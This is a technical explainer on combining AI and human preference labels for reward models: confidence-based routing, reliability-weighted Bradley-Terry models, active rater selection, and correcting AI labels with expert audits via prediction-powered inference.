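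Routing depends on how well an AI rater's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is different from calibration. Suppose an AI rater reports 99% confidence on items it gets right 90% of the time, and 90% confidence on items it gets right 60% of the time. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 95% separates the two groups. An AI rater that reports 70% confidence on every item and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which items to send to people.

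An AI rater's stated confidence is unsafe to take literally because it is often too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 AI raters on pairs with one objectively correct response and found that most were overconfident when they reported high confidence. GPT-4o picked the correct response 49.7% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 points on average. Newer models vary, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and measured the squared error of their stated confidence. Five did worse than a guesser who always reports 25%, while the best two did about as well as a human volunteer with internet access.

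A correction to an AI rater's confidence that works for one task may also fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, adjusted the confidence of AI raters, most of them small, using labels from one kind of task, then applied the adjustment to another. The transferred adjustment did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment based on 16 labels from the new task. A developer who moves from coding questions to medical ones therefore needs some fresh human labels before trusting the old threshold.

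### Choosing the threshold from human labels

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose a confidence threshold without assuming that the AI rater's confidence is calibrated. The developer decides how often the AI rater may disagree with people, say 10% of the time, and has people label a sample of pairs. Starting from a very high threshold, the developer counts the disagreements above it and calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given the sample. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step for as long as this upper limit stays below 10%.

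Suppose the AI rater disagrees with people on 5 of the 100 sampled pairs above a threshold. The true disagreement rate is then below 9.1% with 90% confidence, so the threshold passes. With 8 disagreements, the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is 8%.

Jung and colleagues tried this on pairs of summaries, using 500 human-labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement with human labels. A small model judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to a larger model and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. The models labelled 55.7% of the pairs and left the rest unlabelled. They met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, close to the 90% that the method is meant to guarantee. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 90% met the target in only 42% of the splits.

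The method guarantees agreement with most human raters, so it can't protect against a mistake that most of them make. The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the sample. The method doesn't test whether people would do better on the 44% of pairs left over, and in Xu and colleagues' data people did no better on such pairs.

### Giving people the AI rater's evidence

An AI rater may still be useful on items it can't judge reliably, because it has already searched for evidence. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. The table shows how often a single person was right on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.

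| What people saw | All 280 | Where the AI rater was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing people only the AI rater's evidence helped them when its verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdicts led people to accept its mistakes, which is called over-reliance. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led them into errors, despite warnings that the output could be misleading. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Showing two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, avoided over-reliance but left people no more accurate than if they had worked alone.

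Jain and colleagues then collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take a majority vote, which was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences and raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Some of that rise probably came from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, a difference too small to matter. Showing people everything, including the confidence score, lowered routing's accuracy to 88.9%. Every form of assistance also made people slower. A developer with an experienced workforce may therefore gain nothing from an assistant that helped beginners.

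### How assistance makes human labels less independent

People are valuable partly because they make different mistakes from AI raters, and AI assistance can reduce that difference even when overall accuracy hardly changes. When Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, the accuracy of the people's vote went from 62.5% to 61.7%. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items that a separate run of Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that run got wrong.

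Going by these figures, the correlation between the people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 to 0.62. The correlation between Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, so the assisted people were no more independent of Sonnet than another company's AI model was. By the formula for the effective number of votes, Sonnet and the human vote were together worth 1.23 votes, down from 1.44. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause, but Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. In the latter study, showing people two suggested answers raised their accuracy on low-confidence items from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They were still barely more accurate than the AI rater alone, and cost far more.

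Labels made with AI suggestions are also unsafe as gold labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers mark the themes in community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Workers who saw suggestions largely adopted them and felt more confident, but were no faster. Language models scored significantly better against the assisted labels than against the unassisted ones.

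As a simple precaution, human raters can record a judgment before seeing any AI output, as the annotators did for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring things about a speaker from text. The developer can then use that first judgment to measure the AI rater's accuracy and its overlap with people, and use the judgment revised after seeing the AI output for training.

### Three pools

With three pools, the rule is to send each item to the pool with the highest expected value minus price. Suppose a correct label is worth $100, and a label costs 1 cent from an AI rater, $3 from three generalists and $25 from an expert. Each table cell gives the chance of a correct label and the expected value minus price.

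| Pair | AI rater | Three generalists | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine factual question | 95%, $95 | 85%, $82 | 96%, $71 |
| Which explanation a beginner can follow | 60%, $60 | 75%, $72 | 65%, $40 |
| Disputed drug advice | 60%, $60 | 55%, $52 | 90%, $65 |

The AI rater should label the routine question, the generalists the explanation and the expert the drug advice. The AI rater is equally likely to be right about the explanation and the drug advice, so the developer can't use its confidence to choose between the generalists and the expert. The developer can use the topic instead, if it has measured how well each pool labels items on that topic. When users' preferences diverge, labels from several users are more informative than one expert's.

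Disagreement between AI models is another way to find items for experts. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models from six providers label what tutors were doing in 6,595 utterances from mathematics lessons, choosing from 30 labels. They measured disagreement on an utterance $u$ by the entropy of the votes:

$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

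Here $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$, and $n$ is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. A five-to-one split scores 0.25, and a split of three, two and one scores 0.56. On a preference pair with only two possible labels, the score for six models can't exceed 0.39, so a developer would need a lower cut-off. He and colleagues used models from different providers because, in an earlier trial, switching models changed the labels much more than asking one model to imitate different experts.

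Two education experts each spent less than three hours labelling 60 contested utterances and explaining their choices, without seeing the models' labels. A language model used their explanations to rewrite the codebook, the written instructions that the six models followed. The table shows how often the models' combined labels then matched the experts' on 4,032 other utterances.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
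|---|---|
| The experts' first version | 53.4% |
| The experts' own version after six months of revision | 57.8% |
| AI revisions that the experts checked and edited (better of two versions) | 53.7% |
| Revised from the experts' answers to questions (best of four versions) | 60.5% |
| Revised from the experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |

The experts' time was more useful here than it would have been in ordinary routing, because each explanation could improve thousands of AI labels instead of replacing one. Checking AI-written revisions was a poor use of their time, perhaps because the AI model had to guess which side of a contested boundary was right.

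But the experts had already spent six months on the same project, so newcomers might need far longer than three hours to give explanations as useful as theirs. He and colleagues also didn't have experts explain randomly chosen utterances for comparison, so their results show that expert explanations help, but not how much of the help came from choosing contested cases. Some of it probably did, since the models were less accurate when they disagreed more, and the largest improvement was on the labels they had disagreed on most.

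### Confident mistakes

Routing by confidence leaves an AI rater's confident mistakes in the data. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI rater made about 111 mistakes on the 280 low-confidence sentences and 125 on the 1,638 high-confidence ones, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person.

Asking an AI rater the same question again seldom exposes its mistakes, because it mostly repeats them. Comparing verdicts from different providers' models catches the mistakes they don't share, but when all nine AI raters in Kohli's panel agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

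The remedy is to send people a random share of the confident items as well. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to combine such checks. The developer divides the items into bands by confidence, checks a random sample from each band, and weights the results by the size of the band:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of all items in band $j$, and $\hat\theta_j$ is the AI rater's accuracy on the items sampled from that band. In the fact-checking experiment, the overall accuracy is $0.854 \times 92.4\% + 0.146 \times 60.5\% = 87.7\%$. A developer who checked only the low-confidence sentences would measure an accuracy of 60.5% and have no estimate for the other 1,638 sentences.

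The estimate is sound even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to sort the items into bands. Choi and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, where they knew the true accuracy. When they divided 200 checks among the bands in proportion to band size, the typical error was 2.46 points. Giving each band the same number of checks raised the error to 4.56 points, because many checks went to bands with few answers.

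Random checks correct few labels directly. Checking 5% of the confident sentences in the fact-checking experiment would take 82 checks and find about six mistakes. The developer could use those six to estimate roughly how common confident mistakes were, and might see what they had in common. If most involved preferring a long answer to a short one, the developer could send every confident pair with a large difference in length to people. Even if the 82 checks found no mistakes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.6%.

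*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports a human check of AI labels. Two rounds of AI review had looked for faulty tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and agreed on the labels for 1,400 tasks. Human reviewers who couldn't see those labels then examined 90 of the tasks and changed two labels. Both errors came from a group of 149 tasks that the reviewers had deliberately sampled more heavily, so the estimated error rate for all 1,400 was 0.85%, lower than the 2.2% found in the sample.

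For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound, two people independently reviewed 200 randomly chosen items on which two AI annotators had agreed. The people agreed with each other more than 95% of the time about where the reasoning had gone wrong. This is encouraging, but their rate of agreement with the AI annotators would be more useful.

The people making these checks need to be more accurate than the AI rater on the items they check, and generalists may not be. In the fact-checking experiment, the people's majority vote was about ten points less accurate than the AI rater on the sentences it was confident about, so replacing its labels with theirs would have made the data worse. If their errors were independent, the two would have disagreed on about 23% of those sentences, and the AI rater would have been right in 72% of the disagreements. Generalists can still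 do the first check cheaply, as long as an expert settles their disagreements with a confident AI rater. The expert should also review some of the items they agree on, because both can miss a mistake that is fluently written.

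## Reward models that allow for differences between raters

Routing sends different pairs to different pools, so the labels on one topic may come mostly from experts and those on another mostly from generalists. The Bradley-Terry loss treats them all as equally reliable. A developer can change this by giving each rater $i$ a reliability factor, $b_i$:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(b_i\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

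The standard model is the special case in which everyone's $b$ is 1. If A is better than B by 1 point, a generalist with a $b$ of 0.6 prefers A 65% of the time, and an expert with a $b$ of 1.7 prefers it 85% of the time. Both would be more accurate on a pair with a wider gap and close to guessing on a near-tie. The simplest form of Dawid-Skene, by contrast, gives a rater the same accuracy on every pair.

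### How the factor changes a label's weight

If $\Delta$ is A's learned lead, the loss for a label that favours A is $-\log \sigma(b\Delta)$, and the size of its slope is

$$b\,\sigma(-b\Delta)$$

This is the standard slope, except that the probability of the opposite outcome depends on the rater's own $b$ and is then multiplied by $b$.

| A's learned lead | Vote | Push from the generalist | Push from the expert |
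|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | For either | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 1 | For A | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 1 | For B | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| 3 | For A | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | For B | 0.51 | 1.69 |

At first, the expert's label has 2.8 times the effect of the generalist's. Once A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a vote for B has 3.7 times the effect if it comes from the expert, because the expert would rarely get such a pair wrong. Once A's reward is 3 higher, another expert vote for A has almost no effect, because the model already predicted that vote with near certainty.

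As with log-odds weights, a $b$ of zero gives no influence to a rater who chooses at random, and a negative $b$ reverses the votes of a rater who usually prefers the worse response. At a $b$ of −0.6, the rater picks the better response only 35% of the time, so a vote for A raises the score of B. A rater might get a negative $b$ by misreading the form and clicking the wrong button throughout. With few labels, a careless rater's estimate can also be negative by chance, so a developer should hesitate before reversing anyone's votes.

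### What happens without the factor

Suppose generalists supply 80% of the labels on pairs with a true difference of 1, and experts supply the other 20%. A wins 68.6% of the votes, so a reward model without $b$ learns a difference of $\log(0.686/0.314)$, or about 0.78, on the scale where $b$ is 1. Larger differences shrink by a larger proportion, so a true difference of 3 becomes 2.04.

This would do limited harm if every topic had the same mix of raters, since the better response would still score higher. But suppose this mix rated the cooking questions and the reverse mix, with 80% experts, rated the medical ones. The same true difference of 1 would then become 1.42 in medicine.

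Training adds up scores across topics, so the distortion can change what the chatbot learns. For example, a habit of adding caveats might improve medical answers by 1 point and make cooking answers worse by 1.5. With equal numbers of prompts on each topic, the habit would do more harm than good. But the reward model would score it at +1.42 in medicine and −1.12 in cooking, so training would encourage it unless the algorithm rescales the scores for each prompt. The chatbot may also drift further from its starting point on medical questions, because the score differences grow while the penalty for drifting stays the same.

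With the right values of $b$, the model would learn a difference of 1 in both topics. More labels wouldn't correct a model that lacks $b$. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, simulated raters of differing reliability and fitted the standard model to their choices. As the data grew, the model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less and less often, because they kept narrowing around the wrong values.

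### The anchor problem

The choice probabilities depend only on the product $b_i(r_A - r_B)$. If a developer doubles every $b$ and halves every score difference, the probabilities stay the same, so no number of labels can show which version is right. Xu, Tan and colleagues prove that flipping the sign of every $b$ and every score also fits the data equally well, but reverses the ranking. Dawid-Skene has a similar symmetry.

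The developer therefore has to fix the scale. The simplest way is to adopt a convention, such as Xu, Tan and colleagues' requirement that every $b$ be positive and that the geometric mean of the $b$ values be 1. The scale then depends on who is in the pool, so hiring careless raters changes the size of every score. Setting $b$ to 1 for a stable reference group, such as a permanent panel of experts, avoids this. The developer can also fix the scale using pairs of responses for which they already know how often careful raters prefer each response.

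A single anchor isn't enough if the pools never overlap. If doctors rate only medicine and generalists rate only cooking, the developer could double the doctors' $b$, halve the medical score differences and leave cooking unchanged, and the model would fit the labels just as well. The comparison between topics, which $b$ was meant to fix, would still be arbitrary. Raters who work on both topics link them, but only if they are equally reliable in both. Otherwise each topic needs its own anchor.

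An anchor fixes the scale, but a rater with a high $b$ may still have poor judgment. When a developer estimates $b$ from the labels alone, raters get a high value if their choices agree with the fitted scores. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimated the reliability of eight small language models that compared news summaries. The estimates correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a model made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They correlated less strongly, at 0.72, with how well the model's rankings matched people's. An AI rater that always picks the longer response never makes circular choices, so this method could rate it as highly reliable.

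Using these estimates helped only slightly. The combined ranking's correlation with human scores rose from 0.494, when all raters were treated as equally reliable, to 0.505 with estimated reliability. Xu, Tan and colleagues got a larger gain with a more uneven panel of six weaker and two stronger AI raters, whose estimated $b$ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. The rank correlation with a reference ranking rose from 0.832 to 0.921. But the reference ranking came from the same method fitted to more data, which favoured the version with $b$.

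### Predicting reliability from what is known about a rater

Estimating a separate $b$ for each person takes many labels per person. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead predict it from the rater's characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with chatbots:

$$b(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^{\top}\psi(x)$$

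Here $x$ is the rater's profile, $\psi(x)$ is a list of numbers computed from it, and $\gamma$ holds the weights to be learned. The anchor $\psi_0(x)$ is known and has no adjustable weight. The score $r = \theta^{\top}\phi$ is a weighted sum of the features $\phi$, which a fixed language model computes from each prompt and response.

Learning $\theta$ is an ordinary, well-behaved problem if $\gamma$ is known, and so is learning $\gamma$ if $\theta$ is known. Learning both at once is harder, because the loss can have several low points. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate, taking a small step to improve the scores with reliability held fixed, then a small step to improve reliability with the scores held fixed. They prove that after $T$ rounds with $n$ labels, the total squared error in both sets of weights is, with high probability, at most

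$$\rho^{T} d^2 + \frac{C}{n}$$

where $d$ limits how far from the truth the algorithm started, $\rho$ is below 1 and $C$ is a constant. The first term fades as the algorithm runs. The second shrinks only with more labels, and halving the typical error takes four times as many. The proof assumes that the algorithm starts fairly close to the right answer and that the reliability and score weights are only weakly entangled.

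The method also produces a confidence interval for each score that accounts for uncertainty about both the raters and the responses. In simulations with 200 to 600 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true score 92% to 95% of the time.

Liu, Lu and Sun then applied the method to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Being somewhat familiar with language models raised a rater's estimated $b$ by 0.20 relative to the baseline group, and being aged 55 to 64 raised it by 0.28. Being unsure about having used a language model lowered it by 0.08. Fluent English made almost no difference, at 0.01.

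The confidence intervals for these figures are too narrow, because the method treats all the pairs as independent even though each participant supplied 28 on average. The interval for the older group, for example, is 0.277 to 0.289. The estimates also may not measure competence. People in 75 countries may want different things from a chatbot, and a group with unusual tastes would get a low $b$ however carefully its members chose. Using age or religion to decide how much someone's preferences count would also be hard to defend.

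In a further test, the reward model chose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. The ordinary rule picked the answer with the highest score, and a more cautious rule picked the one whose confidence interval had the highest lower bound. A separate reward model then scored the chosen answers. The cautious rule did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, and by 0.7% to 2.2% in the simplest version. Both rules used the same reward model, so the test shows a benefit from the confidence intervals and not from $b$. The cautious rule also didn't prevent a larger problem, which was that the separate model's scores fell as the number of candidates grew. Under the ordinary rule, they fell from 295 with 40 candidates to 244 with 128.

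### Inferring attention from past choices

Chatbot users also provide labels, for example when ChatGPT shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they meant by their questions, but nobody pays them to read both responses, and a developer can't insert gold questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Users who read the responses will tend to favour the stronger model, while those who click at random will choose each model half the time.

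If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

An $\eta$ of 1 means full attention and 0 means random clicking. If $\mu$ is 90%, a user who picks the stronger model 45 times out of 50 appears fully attentive, while one who picks it 27 times has an estimated $\eta$ of 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the text of the prompts or responses.

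Attentiveness and $b$ affect accuracy on easy pairs differently. A rater with a $b$ of 0.6 is right 65% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 5. A careless rater who is right 65% of the time when the gap is 1 would be right only 81% of the time when it is 5, because they sometimes click at random even on easy pairs. Obvious pairs are therefore the best way to tell a careless rater from one who finds close calls difficult.

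This method also needs an anchor, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive ($\eta$ = 1) with a $\mu$ of 60%, or have an $\eta$ of 0.2 with a $\mu$ of 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to measure $\mu$. An iterative algorithm like Dawid and Skene's then estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and uses that to refine each user's estimate.

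Tests of the method used 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Chatbots trained without the labels from the 20% of users who seemed least attentive did better in every test. On one dataset, the trained chatbot's win rate over the untrained one rose from 63% to 67%, and on another from 67% to 73%. When both responses came from the same model, filtering had no effect, because attentive and careless users could not be told apart.

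The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, but real users may not. The main analysis uses the same $\mu$ for everyone, but a user who asks only simple questions that both models answer well will have a $\mu$ near 50% and look careless. A user who reads every word but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will also look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts, which would help with the first problem but not the second.

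### The expertise problem

The models so far give each rater the same $b$ for every question, but raters often specialise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) pointed out in *The Expertise Problem* that the training algorithm then has to learn which raters are reliable on which questions. They replaced the constant $b_i$ with a function of the two items being compared.

The experiment used simulated control tasks instead of text. Four artificial raters, each reliable in a different part of the task, compared short clips of behaviour, and a learning algorithm trained on their choices. When the algorithm picked a rater at random for each comparison, its average final score was 396 at balancing a pole on a cart and 259 at making a two-legged figure walk. When it always picked the rater most reliable for that comparison, the scores were 756 and 890. The walking result is the stronger evidence, because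 each condition had only five runs and scores on the pole task varied widely between runs.

The experiment shows that it helps to know who is most reliable, but not how to find out, because the algorithm had been told. Some comparisons also fell outside every rater's expertise, usually because the two clips came from different parts of the task. A chatbot developer would face a similar problem if raters had to compare a legal answer with a medical answer to a question about whether an injured worker could claim for a certain treatment. A lawyer could judge the legal answer and a doctor the medical one, but neither could reliably compare the two.

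### Choosing which rater to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable rater isn't always the best one to ask. Less reliable raters can reveal more, because their mistakes indicate how much better one option is than the other. If A is slightly better than B, a perfect rater chooses A every time, just as they would if A were far better. A less reliable rater sometimes chooses B, and does so more often when the gap is small.

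One label carries $b^2 p(1-p)$ of information about the gap, where $p$ is the chance that the rater prefers A. When the true gap is 1, a label from the expert, whose $b$ is 1.7, carries as much information as 4.6 labels from the generalist, whose $b$ is 0.6. When the gap is 3, a label from the generalist carries as much information as 2.5 labels from the expert.

Barnett and colleagues calculate how much each rater's answer should improve the current estimate of the scores, then ask the rater with the largest expected improvement. In a simulation with 21 raters who compared restaurants, this method did better than both choosing raters at random and always asking the most reliable one. The algorithm began with reliable raters to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how good or bad those features were.

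This trick requires knowing each rater's $b$ and depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap between the responses widens. But a crowdworker fooled by fluent prose makes mistakes that have little to do with the size of the gap. Asking experts how much better one response is would measure the gap more directly.

Price also affects which raters to ask. A generalist's label costs about $1.30 and an attorney's $100, so the attorney's 4.6-fold advantage would not be worth paying for if the two differed only in noise. The reason to pay for expensive experts is their private information, which $b$ doesn't represent.

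Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, account for the price of each answer and let the algorithm decide when to ask as well as whom. In a simulated paper-recommendation task, the algorithm could consult three professors, only one of whom was much better than random. It estimated the relevance of each kind of paper far more accurately when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. In a second simulation, COVID-19 tests in a vaccine trial served as the raters. Because tests were expensive, an approach that never tested anyone earned slightly more than the algorithm, but that approach never learned which vaccine was best.

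A developer can also choose the pair and the rater together. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a separate $b$ for each topic and select the pair and rater that together most reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward model's weights. In effect, they look for a pair with features the model has seen little of and a rater whose answer about it would be informative. They prove that, with enough labels, no other selection method leaves less uncertainty by this measure. The proof assumes the values of $b$ are known, but in practice the developer would have to estimate them from earlier labels.

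### When raters want different things

A reliability factor models noise around a single set of scores that all raters share. Freedman and colleagues explicitly assume that raters share these scores, and their method does not cover differences in values. If the assumption is false, estimating $b$ can make the reward model worse.

Suppose half of all pairs differ only in accuracy and half only in length. On the accuracy pairs, generalists and experts both choose the more accurate response 80% of the time. On the length pairs, generalists choose the longer response 80% of the time, and experts choose the shorter one 80% of the time. If generalists supply 80% of the labels, the best-fitting scores match the generalists' preferences. Experts then agree with those scores on 80% of the accuracy pairs and 20% of the length pairs, or half the time overall, so their estimated $b$ is zero. The experts'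 labels therefore have no effect on the reward model, even on accuracy, where experts are as reliable as generalists.

No nonzero value of $b$ would represent the experts correctly. A positive value would mean treating their preference for short answers as mistakes, and a negative one would mean treating their judgments of accuracy as consistently backwards. Representing both pools requires separate scores for each, or a distributional reward model, which at least records that raters disagree.

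A reward model can learn a separate score for each pool of raters if the developer recorded which pool each label came from. If the groups are hidden, pairwise choices may not be enough to find them. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that identifying it requires raters to rank at least three responses.

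When rater pools are recorded, a developer can test for the problem by estimating $b$ separately for different kinds of pairs. Experts who were merely careless would have a low $b$ on both accuracy and length. The experts in this example would have a clearly positive $b$ on accuracy and a clearly negative one on length, which noise alone would be very unlikely to produce in a large sample.

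## Using a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels

A developer with many AI labels and a few expert ones can also correct the AI labels without modelling anyone's reliability. If the experts and the AI label the same random sample of pairs, the developer can measure how far off the AI labels are on average and subtract that error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for scientists with many machine predictions and few real measurements. Survey statisticians were already using the simplest form of the method, which estimates an average.

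Suppose the developer wants to know how often experts would prefer model A's responses to model B's. Let $f$ be 1 if the AI rater prefers A and 0 if it prefers B, and let $y$ record the expert's choice in the same way. With $N$ pairs that only the AI rater has labelled and $n$ audited pairs that both have labelled, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

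Say the AI rater prefers A in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, it prefers A in 72% and experts prefer A in 64%. The AI rater overstates A's win rate by 8 points, so the corrected figure is 62%.

The correction rests on only 400 pairs, so it is uncertain too. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

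If the experts and the AI rater disagree on 20% of the audited pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The 400 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 64%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The 10,000 AI labels alone have a standard error of less than half a point, but they measure the AI rater's preferences rather than the experts'. Adding them to the audit improves the estimate only as much as 56 more expert labels would.

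### How far to adjust the experts' figure

Part of the problem is that the formula relies too heavily on the AI rater. The same estimate can be written as the experts' figure plus an adjustment:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the experts' 64%, and $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the AI rater's 70% and 72%. The AI rater chose A slightly more often in the audit than in the larger set, so the audited pairs probably happened to favour A, and 64% is probably a little high. The original formula sets $\lambda$ to 1 and subtracts the full 2-point difference. But the AI rater doesn't perfectly predict what experts would have chosen, so a smaller adjustment is better.

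*PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that chooses $\lambda$ automatically. In this example the best value is 0.57, which gives an estimate of 62.9% with a standard error of 2.0 points. This makes the audit as informative as 567 expert labels. Even a modest statistical gain can be worthwhile, because at $100 per attorney label and one cent per AI label, about $100 of AI labels would replace $16,700 of attorneys' work.

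If the AI rater is useless, $\lambda$ falls to about zero and the estimate comes from the expert labels alone. If $\lambda$ were fixed at 1, the combined estimate would be less precise than the expert-only estimate once the AI rater and the experts disagreed on more than about 23% of pairs.

The audited pairs have to be a random sample, not the ones that a routing rule sent to experts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not depend on the audited data. If a developer rewrites the AI rater's prompt until it matches the experts on the 400 audited pairs, the measured gap on those pairs will be small, but the gap on the other 10,000 may not have shrunk. The developer therefore needs a separate set of expert labels for writing the prompt.

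### Why AI labels can't replace most of the audit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that, with random sampling and yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can do better than the tuned correction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the AI labels and the expert labels, then $n$ expert labels can become worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the audit example, $\rho$ is 0.55, so even an unlimited supply of AI labels would only raise the effective number of expert labels from 400 to 576.

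Their main result is a limit on AI raters that are no more capable than the model they judge. If the AI rater scores the model's answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. The AI labels can then at most double the value of the expert labels, so the developer still needs at least half as many expert labels as it would without the AI labels.

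Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an AI rater grades 900 of the 1,000 answers accurately. There are then 100 wrong answers and 100 grading mistakes. If the rater passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones, its labels raise the value of the expert labels by at most 25%. If it catches every wrong answer but fails 100 right ones, the maximum increase is 80%. If it passes every answer, its labels add nothing, even though 90% of them are correct. The best-case increase approaches 100% only as both the chatbot and the AI rater approach perfect accuracy.

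This result doesn't cover the earlier audit, because the AI rater agrees with the experts on 80% of pairs while A wins only 64%. The general formula still limits the audit's gain to 44%. A better AI rater raises the limit. If the rater made half as many mistakes as the model, each expert label could be worth up to four expert labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible gain on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The gain was less than twofold except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the AI rater's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The same limits apply to crowdworkers, whose labels are of little use for measuring a chatbot that is more accurate than their majority vote.

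Skipping the audit can be much worse than paying for it, because even an accurate AI rater can rank models backwards. Suppose the rater marks an answer as right only when it matches its own, and several newer models correctly answer every question the rater does, plus some it gets wrong. The rater counts those additional right answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues constructed such a case with GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time. A Llama 3 rater that was right 79% of the time scrambled the ranking of ten real models but didn't fully reverse it.

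### One audit for several models

A developer who compares ten chatbots would rather not pay for ten audits. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for errors in medical tests, seems to offer a way out. It measures two properties of the AI rater: $q_1$, how often it chooses A when experts do, and $q_0$, how often it chooses B when experts do. If the AI rater prefers A in a share $\hat p$ of pairs, the corrected share is

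$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses. In the audit example, $q_1$ is 91% and $q_0$ is 61%, so J is 0.52.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two rates to show which way uncorrected labels err. This AI rater would overstate A's win rate if the true rate were below 81% and understate it if the true rate were higher. It therefore makes strong and weak chatbots look more alike than they are.

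The Rogan-Gladen estimate is another case of the formula with $\lambda$, which here equals 1/J.

| Method | $\lambda$ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0 | 64.0% | 2.4 points |
| Tuned correction | 0.57 | 62.9% | 2.0 points |
| Original prediction-powered estimate | 1 | 62.0% | 2.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.93 | 60.1% | 3.7 points |

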